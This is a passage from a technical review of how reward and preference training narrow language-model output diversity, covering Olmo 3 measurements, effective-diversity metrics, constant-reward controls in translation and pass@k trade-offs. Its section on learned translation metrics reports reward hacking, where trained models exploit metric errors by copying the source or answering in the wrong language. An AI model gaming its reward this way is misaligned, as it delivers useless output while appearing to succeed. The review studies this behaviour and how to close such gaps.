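Karouzos and colleagues do not explain how they averaged over models, which could account for small differences between the columns but not for the gap on MBPP. For the finished Think model, distance fell by 0.202 over all outputs (from 0.291 to 0.089) and by 0.132 over correct ones (from 0.196 to 0.064), so the second drop is 65% of the first. The published 38% may be the complement, the share of the loss due to removed errors. If so, MBPP resembles mathematics, and the claim that narrowing in code is mostly the removal of errors depends on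 HumanEval alone.

HumanEval is a weak basis for it. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) at least once, and $D_c$ needs two correct programs for the same problem. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the base model's accuracy on this benchmark, 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. Finally, 15% to 30% of the benchmark's text overlaps with the datasets used for later training, compared with about 1% or less for MBPP, and a model that has memorised a solution will repeat it.

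On any of these tasks, a weak model's correct outputs come mostly from the easier prompts, while a strong model's come from nearly all the prompts. $D_c^{\text{base}}$ and $D_c^{\text{trained}}$ therefore average over different prompts. A cleaner comparison would use only the prompts on which both models have several correct outputs.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much correct programs differ in structure. They parsed each program into a tree of nested parts and calculated the fraction of small subtrees that two programs do not have in common. They compare the Think model's 0.53 on HumanEval with 0.89 for other models on MBPP, but programs for different benchmarks differ for many reasons. Within HumanEval, the score changed little, from 0.590 for the base model to 0.531 for Think and 0.593 for Instruct. Within MBPP, it fell from 0.927 for the base model to 0.590 for Think and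 0.693 for Instruct. The correct MBPP programs became much more alike in structure, which fits the recalculated share better than the published one.

### Is it just quality control?

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the loss of diversity is partly quality control and partly harmful collapse, in proportions that depend on the task. They attribute the view that it is just quality control to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025).

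Pure quality control would leave the correct outputs as varied as before. On HumanEval they did stay roughly as varied, though that figure may be unreliable. They became less varied in mathematics and on IFEval, where the distance between correct outputs fell from 0.333 in the base model to 0.187 in Think and 0.155 in Instruct. The reply to Lake and colleagues therefore holds within its limited scope, and the corrected figure for MBPP would strengthen it.

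Defenders of the quality-control view can still reply that a response may pass the check without being good. IFEval tests whether a response obeys constraints on its format. A response can obey them and still ramble or stray off topic, and a base model probably writes many such responses. Some of the 83% could therefore come from removing bad responses that pass the check. The same applies more weakly in mathematics, because the checker compared only final answers, whereas Yu and colleagues look for invalid reasoning. These shares are better read as the loss left unexplained by failed checks than as the loss of good answers.

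Karouzos and colleagues also argue that the narrowing makes *majority voting* less useful. In this method, a user samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. Voting over 16 samples raised the base model from 56.0% to 80.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison between models with equal accuracy is more informative. Two versions both scored about 49% on algebra problems, and the one with twice the distance between correct solutions gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the other. Variety among correct solutions is unlikely to have caused the larger gain, since correct solutions by different methods still count as votes for the same answer. Voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered enough that the right one is the most common.

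### Which stage removed the variety

The changes at each stage of Olmo 3's training differ greatly between tasks, which the stage averages don't show. The table gives the change at each stage, in the order supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reward training, as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance. Preference tuning here means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

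| Task | Think, by stage | Think, left at the end | Instruct, by stage | Instruct, left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | −53, −2, +1 | 46 | −24, −19, +1 | 59 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70, −8, +11 | 33 | −20, −53, −1 | 26 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | −80, −6, +6 | 20 | −37, −44, 0 | 18 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | 30 | −39, +21, −37 | 45 |
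| Short Python problems (MBPP) | −72, +1, +1 | 31 | −62, −13, −2 | 24 |
| Format instructions (IFEval) | −45, −7, +9 | 56 | −51, −5, 0 | 44 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | 37 | −49, −9, −4 | 37 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | −62, −4, +4 | 38 | −38, −23, −5 | 34 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to how much variety each stage had left to remove. Think learned to imitate two related teachers that write in a narrow range of ways, so its own range was already narrow when preference tuning began. Instruct still had variety, especially in its summaries, and preference tuning removed much of it. The explanation is reasonable but untested, because nobody retrained a model with more teachers and everything else unchanged.

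Reward training itself usually changed little in either line, but it removed 37 points for Instruct on GSM8K. The distance over all outputs fell from 0.141 to 0.078, and the distance over correct outputs fell by the same amount, from 0.137 to 0.074, so the removal of errors explains essentially none of the loss. Accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. On geometry problems, the same stage of the same model raised accuracy from 23% to 43%, while the distance between correct solutions rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.087. Embedding distance can't distinguish a loss of methods from a loss of wordings. Grade-school problems often have one obvious method, so the GSM8K loss may have been mostly in wording.

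The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's diversity but improved little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the diversity, and those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%. One later model with code rewards improved much more, from solving 1.6% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt to solving 66.5%. Its correct programs scored 0.576 for structural variety, close to the base model's 0.590, though the base figure again comes from few problems.

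### Summaries and stories, which no program can check

Karouzos and colleagues could not compute $D_c$ for summaries because no program can sort them into right and wrong ones. Instead, they had GPT-4.1-mini compare each model's summaries with reference summaries, following Kirk and colleagues' work on RLHF. Each cell below gives the embedding distance between a model's outputs, then the share of comparisons the model won.

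| Model | Reddit posts | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.353, 26% | 0.279, 48% | 0.451, 27% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.268, 72% | 0.223, 20% | 0.282, 52% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.207, 78% | 0.072, 95% | 0.081, 95% |
| Think, finished | 0.161, 38% | 0.091, 98% | 0.092, 96% |
| Think, finished, with reasoning switched off | 0.323, 13% | 0.220, 50% | 0.167, 74% |

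On the two news sets, both finished models lost most of their variety and nearly always beat the reference summary. That is probably a good trade-off for a reader who wants only one summary. But on Reddit posts, the finished Instruct model kept more variety than Think and beat the reference twice as often, so Think's greater loss of variety did not come with better summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, supervised fine-tuning cut the Instruct line's variety by a fifth, and its win rate fell from 48% to 20%.

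The bottom row comes from a test of whether the reasoning format causes the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this recovered diversity on no task, and conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights rather than the format. The mathematics results support this conclusion. On GSM8K the distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, though accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. But on summarisation the distance roughly doubled, which does not fit their general claim. Win rates also fell sharply there, so much of the extra variety was probably bad summaries, and the increase in distance alone does not show that switching off the reasoning repaired the model.

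The judge nearly always preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's, and embedding distance fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won 49% to 55% of comparisons with it. We can't tell from these figures whether the stories that disappeared were bad or good. To find out, an evaluator has to score each story for quality and include the scores in the measure of variety.

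### More good outputs from a less varied model

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, do this with a measure they call *effective semantic diversity*. For K sampled outputs $g_1, \ldots, g_K$, let V(g) be 1 if g is acceptable and let S(g) be its meaning. The simplest version counts distinct acceptable meanings and divides by the number of samples:

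$$\text{Div}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\big|\{S(g_k) : V(g_k) = 1\}\big|}{K}$$

Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 10 work and 9 of those do different things. Another also writes 32, of which 20 work and 14 of those do different things. The second model's working programs are less varied (70% are distinct, against 90%), but it scores higher, 0.44 (14/32) against 0.28 (9/32), because more of its programs work. The score depends on both the success rate and the variety among successes, as the entropy identity does.

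The count works only when K is the same for every model. A model with four possible meanings scores 0.5 after 8 samples if all four have appeared, and at most 0.125 after 32. When Shypula and colleagues compare only the working programs, whose number differs from model to model, they use an average over pairs:

$$\text{Div}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{j<k} d(g_j, g_k)$$

For programs, they define d as 0 if both programs fail or if both work and do the same thing, and as 1 otherwise. Read literally, this counts a working program and a broken one as fully different. A model with 16 broken programs and 16 identical working ones would score 0.52, while one with 32 identical working programs would score 0, so failures would raise the score. The problem disappears when only working programs remain, which is where the pairwise version is needed. For unfiltered outputs, setting d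 to 0 whenever either program fails would fix it.

The programming test uses 108 contest problems, rewritten to describe the input but not the goal. For example, one prompt specifies up to 30 datasets of four real numbers each and asks for a function that processes them. A program is acceptable if it runs without error and returns something on every test input, and two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on all of them. Unlike in most coding tasks, the programs' behaviour may vary, and a difference in algorithm alone doesn't count, so a bubble sort and a quicksort have the same meaning.

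Shypula and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including the openly post-trained Tulu models, using three prompt templates. They report differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with values above 0.8 conventionally considered large. Models trained by reinforcement learning produced a greater number of distinct working programs than supervised models (d = 2.49), chiefly because far more of their programs worked (d = 3.19). But their working programs were more repetitive (d = −3.12). DPO models showed no significant gain over supervised models in distinct working programs. A function that just adds up its inputs would count as working, so these results measure variety among programs that run, whether or not they are useful.

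For stories, V and similarity are both scores from 0 to 1 that GPT-4.1-mini assigns, and the distance between two stories is

$$d(g, g') = V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1 - \text{Sim}(g, g')\big)$$

Shypula and colleagues report that, across 100 writing prompts, preference-tuned models have more effective diversity than supervised models (d = 1.54), with a larger gain for reinforcement learning (d = 2.76). Their raw scores do not consistently support this. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, for Llama 3.1 70B and the models developers trained from it.

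| Version | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Effective variety | Effective variety with two examples and reasoning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56 | 60 | 18.0 | 17.8 |
| Tulu 3, supervised | 68 | 57 | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| Tulu 3, preference-tuned | 90 | 25 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 92 | 21 | 16.0 | 19.6 |
| Meta's own Instruct version | 69 | 29 | 11.3 | 5.2 |

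The first three columns of scores come from a prompt without examples, on which the supervised model has the most effective variety. The preference-tuned model has the most on the prompt with examples and reasoning. Among the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, averages over the three prompts range from 18.8 to 19.4, with the supervised model slightly ahead. The Tulu models usually score above their base models, but Meta's chat and Instruct versions, which also had preference training, score below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons. The broad claim that preference tuning increases effective diversity is therefore much better supported for the programs than for the stories.

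Like any single score, the story formula can also give a varied, mediocre writer about the same score as a polished, repetitive one, much as happened with the two trained policies in the worked example. If two stories have a quality of 0.6 each and a similarity of 0.4, d is 0.22. If they have a quality of 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.75, d is 0.20. Someone who will only use good stories should set a minimum quality, discard the stories below it, and then report separately how many passed and how different they are.

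### When diversity measures disagree

The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on the same outputs. These are the scores from Karouzos and colleagues for stories:

| Measure | What it captures | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | Variety of vocabulary and phrasing | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Embedding distance | Difference in overall meaning | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
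| Vendi Score | Effective number of dissimilar stories | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Contradiction score | Logical conflict between stories | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

Training more than tripled the variety of wording but reduced the variety of meaning by over 60%. The lexical measure pools the 16 outputs, counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens, and divides by the number expected if every token were a random draw from the model's vocabulary. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models express the same content in varied words. But part of the rise may come from less repetition within each story. Because the measure pools all the text, a base model that repeats phrases within one story gets a low score however different its stories are from each other.

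The *Vendi Score* divides the matrix of similarities between all pairs of outputs by the number of outputs, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. It is 1 if all the outputs are identical and 16 if sixteen outputs have nothing in common. Two unrelated groups of eight identical outputs give exactly 2. The Think model scores about 1.3 on GSM8K. Fifteen identical solutions and one unrelated one would give that score, but so could sixteen solutions that all differ slightly. The score uses the same embeddings as the embedding distance, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

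The contradiction score comes from a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the outputs imply each other, 1 if they are unrelated and above 1 if they conflict. To compare whole stories, Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position, comparing, for example, the third sentence of one story with the third of another. Two stories that tell the same plot at different paces could easily look unrelated, so the nearly flat scores are weak evidence that the plots stayed different.

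For stories, embedding distance is the most credible of the four. In tests by Jain and colleagues, it matched people's judgements of creative writing about as well as language-model judges did, though those people agreed poorly with one another.

Diversity measures for code also conflict. In the Instruct line, preference tuning raised the structural diversity of correct HumanEval programs from 0.591 to 0.674 but lowered their diversity in a code-specific embedding from 0.167 to 0.113. The same happened on MBPP. Shypula and colleagues found that code embeddings rated a base model as the most diverse even though very few of its programs ran. They also found that reinforcement learning reduced variety in wording and syntax while the number of distinct working behaviours rose. Running the programs shows whether their behaviour differs, but checking whether their methods differ requires a structural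 measure or a judge that sorts programs by algorithm.

Scores with the same name are not comparable across studies either. Karouzos and colleagues measured distinct word sequences on prompts from a story collection and obtained 0.23 for their base model. Shypula and colleagues used prompts from the same collection and obtained more than 0.96 for each of their base models, but they tested different models, counted only four-token sequences and compared stories two at a time. Nearly every model scored 0.97 or higher on their measure, which leaves almost no room to show a change. An evaluator therefore has to score the reference model and the trained model with the same measure, number of samples and sampling settings, rather than take the reference model's score from another paper.

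## Translation: testing whether the reward or mere peakiness produced the gain

Measures of diversity and quality can show that a model's outputs have narrowed and improved, but not that the reward caused the improvement. Reward training also makes a model more confident, which may raise its scores regardless of what the reward measures. Researchers in machine translation tested this by training a system on a reward that carried no information.

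### The constant-reward control

The test compares two training runs that start from the same model and differ only in the reward. One run uses the real reward, such as a score for translation quality. The other gives every output the same reward, regardless of quality. If both runs improve equally, the real reward did not cause the gain, because the second run improved without it.

A constant reward of 1 changes the model if no baseline is subtracted from it. The update for a sampled translation y is then $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Supervised training would take the same step if y were the correct translation, so the model learns from its own samples as if they were all correct. If the average reward were the baseline, every advantage would be zero and the model wouldn't change.

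On average these steps cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Even when the reward is constant, individual updates change the model's probabilities. Suppose a model choosing the next word gives "begin" a probability of 0.8 and "start" a probability of 0.2, and either word earns a reward of 1. If it samples "begin", the update widens the gap between the two words' raw scores by 0.4 times the learning rate. If it samples "start", the gap narrows by 1.6 times the learning rate. The expected change is zero, since 0.8 × 0.4 equals 0.2 × 1.6. But four steps in five make the model more confident, and if this context comes up only five times, there is about a one-in-three chance that the model never samples "start" and so never gets the larger correction.

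In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) describe a *peakiness effect*, in which the tokens that were most likely at the start of reward training gain probability even if they are not the most rewarding.

### Equal gains with and without information

Choshen and colleagues first isolated the effect by simulating a single softmax layer, the last part of a translation model, which turns raw scores into probabilities over 30,715 tokens. They took the starting scores from a pretrained system. With a constant reward, one update lowered average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85, and far more updates raised the combined probability of the top ten tokens than lowered it.

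The researchers then made the reward informative. One token, the target, earned 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, making the policy practically deterministic. But the target became the most probable token in that time only if it had started in second place. Targets that started below fourth place barely moved even after a million steps, roughly as many as they estimate for a real training run. In this simulation, a policy with near-zero entropy had therefore often settled on a second-best token.

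The main experiment trained a real German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. Average token entropy, measured over samples of 1,000 contexts (each a source sentence plus the words translated so far), fell from 3.45 to 2.82. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When Choshen and colleagues repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, BLEU rose to 30.72.

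The constant-reward run gained 0.41 points without any information about quality, so the 0.42 points from the real reward are no evidence that the system learned from it. This does not prove that peakiness caused either gain, and the paper claims only that it may have contributed. Peakiness may not be the cause, because sharpening every next-token distribution by the same factor leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, and a system that always takes the most probable token would then produce the same translations. Training has to reorder some tokens to change those translations, and it did so in a similar pattern under both rewards, with more reference tokens moving into first place and fewer remaining in second. Training the system on its own samples may have caused the reordering, with peakiness as a by-product.

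The two systems could also have equal average scores even if the real reward improved one set of sentences and the constant reward improved another, so this control should compare them sentence by sentence as well as overall.

### A reply with a harder task

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the system in the original experiment had little left to learn from the reward because it had already trained on the same kind of data. In their in-domain setting, they pretrained a German-to-English system on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks, and then did the reward training on the same talks. In their cross-domain setting, they pretrained on WMT15, a much larger collection built for news translation, and then did the reward training on the talks. They ran each experiment three times.

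In the in-domain experiments, they varied peakiness by changing the sampling temperature during training. The average probability of the most probable token rose by 17% at a temperature of 1.2 and by 30% at 0.8. When translating by always taking the most probable token, the two systems scored 33.88 and 33.80 BLEU, respectively, up from 33.49 before reward training, so the larger increase in peakiness brought no extra gain.

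The in-domain constant-reward run gained almost nothing (33.53), but this doesn't show whether peakiness helps, because the run hardly made the model peakier. It raised the top token's probability by only 1%, compared with 25% for the ordinary BLEU reward.

The reward mattered a great deal across domains. The BLEU scores below are for beam search, which keeps the five best partial translations at each step. The reference token is the human translation's token at that position.

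| Reward training on the talks | Rise in the top token's average probability | Change in the reference token's probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, sampling temperature 1.2 | 79% | +0.082 | 21.58 |
| BLEU reward | 89% | +0.095 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, sampling temperature 0.8 | 95% | +0.102 | 23.82 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 95% | +0.103 | 24.53 |
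| Minimum risk training | 104% | +0.126 | 27.08 |
| Constant reward | 115% | −0.123 | 20.35 |

*Minimum risk training* samples several translations of each sentence (five here) and weights each translation's reward by its relative probability under the model. It gained 6.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the plain BLEU reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer say that BLEU gains are not tied to peakiness in either setting. The cross-domain figures only partly support this, because peakier models scored higher across the three temperatures. Comparing minimum risk training with the constant reward gives better evidence. Both made the model extremely confident, but the reference token's probability rose by 0.126 under minimum risk training and fell by 0.123 under the constant reward. The information in the reward therefore determined whether the added confidence went to better or worse tokens.

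The BLEU score in the last row may be wrong. It equals the pretrained score exactly, with zero deviation across three runs, and the same is true at two other beam widths and on the development set, the data used for tuning. But the percentage and absolute changes together imply that the top token's average probability rose from about 0.45 to 0.97. A model that changed this much is unlikely to get exactly the same score, and according to the paper's text, its scores deteriorated.

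The most likely explanation is that every later checkpoint did worse than the starting model on the development set, so the selection procedure kept the starting model for the BLEU test, while the peakiness figures describe a later checkpoint. This is an inference, because the appendix lists learning rates, random seeds and the patience setting but not which checkpoint supplied each figure. A run that trained on the model's own translations without any reward shows the same pattern of an unchanged BLEU score and a sharp rise in peakiness. If the inference is right, the 20.35 means that the constant reward never helped at that learning rate, and it may still have done damage. At a tenth of that learning rate, the constant reward raised BLEU by 0.09 points.

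Together the two papers show that a small BLEU gain alongside a fall in entropy is weak evidence that the reward produced the gain, at least when the system has already trained on similar data. They also show that an informative reward can produce large gains when the system has something left to learn, and that peakiness alone does not reproduce them. Training with a constant reward gained 0.41 points in one in-domain experiment and almost nothing in the other. The systems, learning rates and baselines differed, and nobody has isolated the cause. Neither paper measured how many different acceptable translations the systems could still produce.

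### How far entropy should fall

Choshen and colleagues mention in passing a useful benchmark for sharpening. If training had converged, they write, token entropy should have dropped substantially, "if not to 0 (overfit)", then to the average entropy of the valid next tokens. In symbols, let $q(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)$ be a distribution over only those tokens that can continue an acceptable translation. The benchmark is then

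$$H_{\text{valid}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,H(q(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x))\,]$$

where the average runs over source sentences and partial translations. At a point where only "Tuesday" can follow, the entropy should fall to 0. Where "begin" and "start" are equally good, it should fall to ln 2, or 0.69. A policy that removes only wrong tokens ends up at the benchmark, and one that goes lower has begun to favour some valid wordings over others. For someone who needs a single translation, that is harmless.

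A policy could have the right entropy and the wrong tokens, so reaching the benchmark does not prove success. The benchmark also fits poorly with the rest of the paper, where Choshen and colleagues assume for simplicity that each position has exactly one valid token, the one in the reference translation. Under that assumption, $H_{\text{valid}}$ is zero everywhere and any remaining entropy is error. The assumption also affects their finding that, in about half of the contexts where the system's first choice differed from the reference token, the reference token was not among the top three, because some of those first choices may have been good synonyms.

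Translators disagree far too much for the assumption to hold. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, had annotators build networks of interchangeable phrases for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, so that every path through a network is one English translation. For example, "the approval rate" could combine with "was close to zero" or "was practically zero". The annotators' combined networks had a median of 21 billion paths for the Arabic sentences and 26 billion for the Chinese, yet they left out many valid translations. Turning an independent human translation into the nearest path meant editing 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, though about half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the" or a spelling variant.

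These counts allow a crude estimate of the benchmark. If all 21 billion translations were equally likely, sequence entropy would be ln(21 billion), or about 23.8 nats. The sentences averaged 24 words, which gives about 1 nat per word. Real translators prefer some wordings, which would lower the figure, while the missing translations would raise it. Choshen's team measured 2.82 after training, well above 1, though for a different language pair with the same target language. This fits their reading that training had stopped short of the benchmark, and it suggests that most of the entropy lost in the drop from 3.45 did not come from valid wordings. These figures are averages, so some contexts may have lost good options while others kept bad ones.

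Comparing a model's samples with several human translations gives a more direct estimate. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) selected 500 English sentences to translate into French and another 500 to translate into German. They collected ten new translations of each sentence, each by a different person, then measured the overlap between two translations of the same sentence, using one as the reference for the other.

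| Pair of translations | BLEU, English to French | BLEU, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Two human translations | 44.5 | 32.1 |
| Two samples from the model | 28.6 | 24.2 |

The model's samples differed more from each other than the human translations did, so this supervised system was too spread out before any reward training. Even 10,000 samples covered only about a quarter of its probability. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports that 1,000 samples covered between 16% and 58% on average, depending on the language pair. In models like these, some loss of entropy corrects the excess spread. But if a model's French samples overlapped much more than the human score of 44.5 after reward training, the model would have become less varied than a group of human translators.

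Reducing the spread of outputs still leaves out some valid translations. Ott and colleagues compared 200 translations from a wide beam search with 200 random samples. Scored against the closest of ten human translations, the beam outputs averaged 56.4 BLEU and the samples 39.1. But the beam outputs came close to only 5.0 of the ten human translations on average, while the samples came close to 7.4. The samples therefore included many poor translations along with valid ones that the more probable beam outputs left out.

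How much spread is right also depends on the sentence. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, measured a sentence's ambiguity by the average number of edits between its human references, divided by their average length. They found translation much more ambiguous than grammar correction. A grammar model with the same architecture as the translation model put about 40% of its probability on its best output. The English-to-German model gave its 100 best translations less probability in total when the references disagreed more (rank correlation −0.53).

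This suggests a test for reward training that none of these papers ran. If training removes mainly errors, entropy should fall on all sentences but stay higher for the ambiguous ones. If entropy falls close to zero regardless of how much human translators disagree, the policy has dropped valid wordings too. The test needs only a few hundred sentences with several reference translations each.

BLEU itself can push a policy towards this kind of loss. One English question in Ott and colleagues' data contains the phrase "this election". The French reference has "cette élection", and one of the model's samples has "ce choix", a valid alternative. But "choix" is masculine and "élection" feminine, so other words in the sentence change form too, and the sample gets a low BLEU score. Reward training on that score would make a good translation less likely.

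Sharpening can also raise BLEU without making any translation better. Suppose human translators write "begin" 80% of the time and "start" 20%, and both are correct. A model that samples in the same proportions matches a randomly chosen reference 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one that always writes "begin" matches 80% of the time. The second model scores higher but makes no fewer errors, and it never produces "start", which is also correct.

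### Training on learned quality metrics

Many recent systems train on learned metrics, which predict how people would rate a translation. These can score a valid translation highly even if it differs from the reference, and some need no reference. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) fine-tuned the multilingual translation model NLLB-200 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled translation against the others for the same sentence. The reward averaged COMET-Kiwi, a metric trained on professional ratings, and LaBSE, which compares the meanings of source and translation.

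The best checkpoints improved on all 13 target languages in chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference in short sequences of characters and words. To test whether readers would notice, the researchers showed annotators 50 pairs of translations per language without saying which system produced each one. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ had risen by 3.9 points, annotators preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs and the original in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where it had risen by 0.4 to 2 points, their preferences did not differ significantly from chance. Readers would probably not have noticed the gain of 0.4 BLEU points in the constant-reward experiment either, though BLEU and chrF++ points are not directly comparable.

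Tibetan gained 3 points at its best checkpoint, but in a longer run its chrF++ fell from a starting level above 20 to below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues say this happened because all the translations of a sentence came to earn nearly the same reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so three translations with rewards of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702 get almost the same advantages as three with 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The policy then makes large updates based mostly on noise in the metric. This explanation is plausible, but similar rewards do not imply similar translations. The paper's main text reports neither token entropy nor variety between samples, and it includes no constant-reward run, so it is unclear whether the translations had already become alike before quality collapsed.

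*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at metric gaming, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the metric's errors. It examined MetricX, a learned metric that runs from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. For one sentence to be translated from English into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36, better than the −2.91 for one of the model's own Chinese attempts. A rewording in English scored −3.08. In some language pairs, training on such a metric can lead a model to simply repeat the source sentence.

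Copying the source is a clear case of harmful sharpening, since there is only one way to do it. Ott and colleagues had seen the same failure in supervised systems whose training data contained a few untranslated sentences. Those systems were very unlikely to start copying, but after about three copied words, each further copied word was nearly certain. An evaluator who looked only at peakiness and the learned score would wrongly judge a copying model successful.

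Liu and colleagues closed these gaps by giving the lowest score to any output in the wrong language and adding a term that checks whether source and translation match word for word. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 57 to 67 on a 100-point scale, as judged by a separate language model using reference translations. For comparison, they also sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest reward and used it for ordinary supervised training. That raised a BLEU variant from 17.3 to 18.8, while reinforcement learning reached 19.5. A further run on randomly chosen samples would have shown how much of the supervised gain came from the reward and how much from the training itself. The main results cover quality and language, but not entropy or variety.

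Three other papers mention related symptoms. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes repetitive outputs late in training and a penalty added to counter them. In *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement* (2025), the reward rose throughout training, while a separate quality metric peaked at step 416 and then fell slightly. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) discusses low entropy after supervised fine-tuning, but as an obstacle to further training rather than a loss of good translations.

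Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, a constant reward has no effect on the model and no longer works as a control, since the real reward would look good by default. A better control is to compute the real rewards and then shuffle them at random among the translations of each sentence. The advantages keep the same sizes but become unrelated to quality. If the shuffled run improves as much as the real one, something other than the content of the reward produced the gain. If it doesn't, the evaluator should still check how much sharper each model became, because a control that barely sharpens the policy, as in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's in-domain run, is weak evidence about peakiness.

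## Mathematics and code: one reliable answer against coverage over many attempts

A program can check any attempt at a coding exercise or a problem with a known numerical answer, so an evaluator can measure both how often a model succeeds on a single try and whether it succeeds at least once in a hundred. Reward training usually improves the single-try success rate, but researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how it affects success over many tries.

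### One attempt and many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

For a single try, pass@1 is just p. Evaluators average these values over a set of problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. Reward training raises the solve rate on problem A from 0.30 to 0.90, but lowers it on problem B from 0.05 to 0.

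| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before training | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| pass@1 after training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| pass@64 before training | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| pass@64 after training | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The original model overtakes the trained one at only five attempts, with coverage of 0.53 against 0.50. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who asks once, because it is right more than twice as often, but someone who can run 64 programs against a set of tests should use the original. That advantage depends on having a checker, because the original model solves B only about three times in 64 attempts, and a user who can't recognise the correct solutions gains little from them. Coverage also matters to a developer who plans more reward training, since the model has to sample a correct solution before training can reinforce it.

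*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a similar two-problem example to explain why pass@1 often rises while pass@k falls at large k. Reward training tends to push the solve rates of some problems towards 100% and lower those of others.

The true solve rate is unknown, so evaluators draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

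The fraction is the share of possible k-sample groups that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 0.25 into the first formula would give 0.44. That formula's estimates are too low on average, whereas the binomial version is unbiased.

If no sample is correct, the estimate is 0, but the model may still be able to solve the problem. After 256 failures, a solve rate as high as 1.2% is compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level.

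### Base models that overtake at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models scored higher with a single attempt, but the base models typically caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

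One of their runs shows how the trade-off develops. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level mathematics benchmark, and tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on the 500 competition problems in MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
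| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

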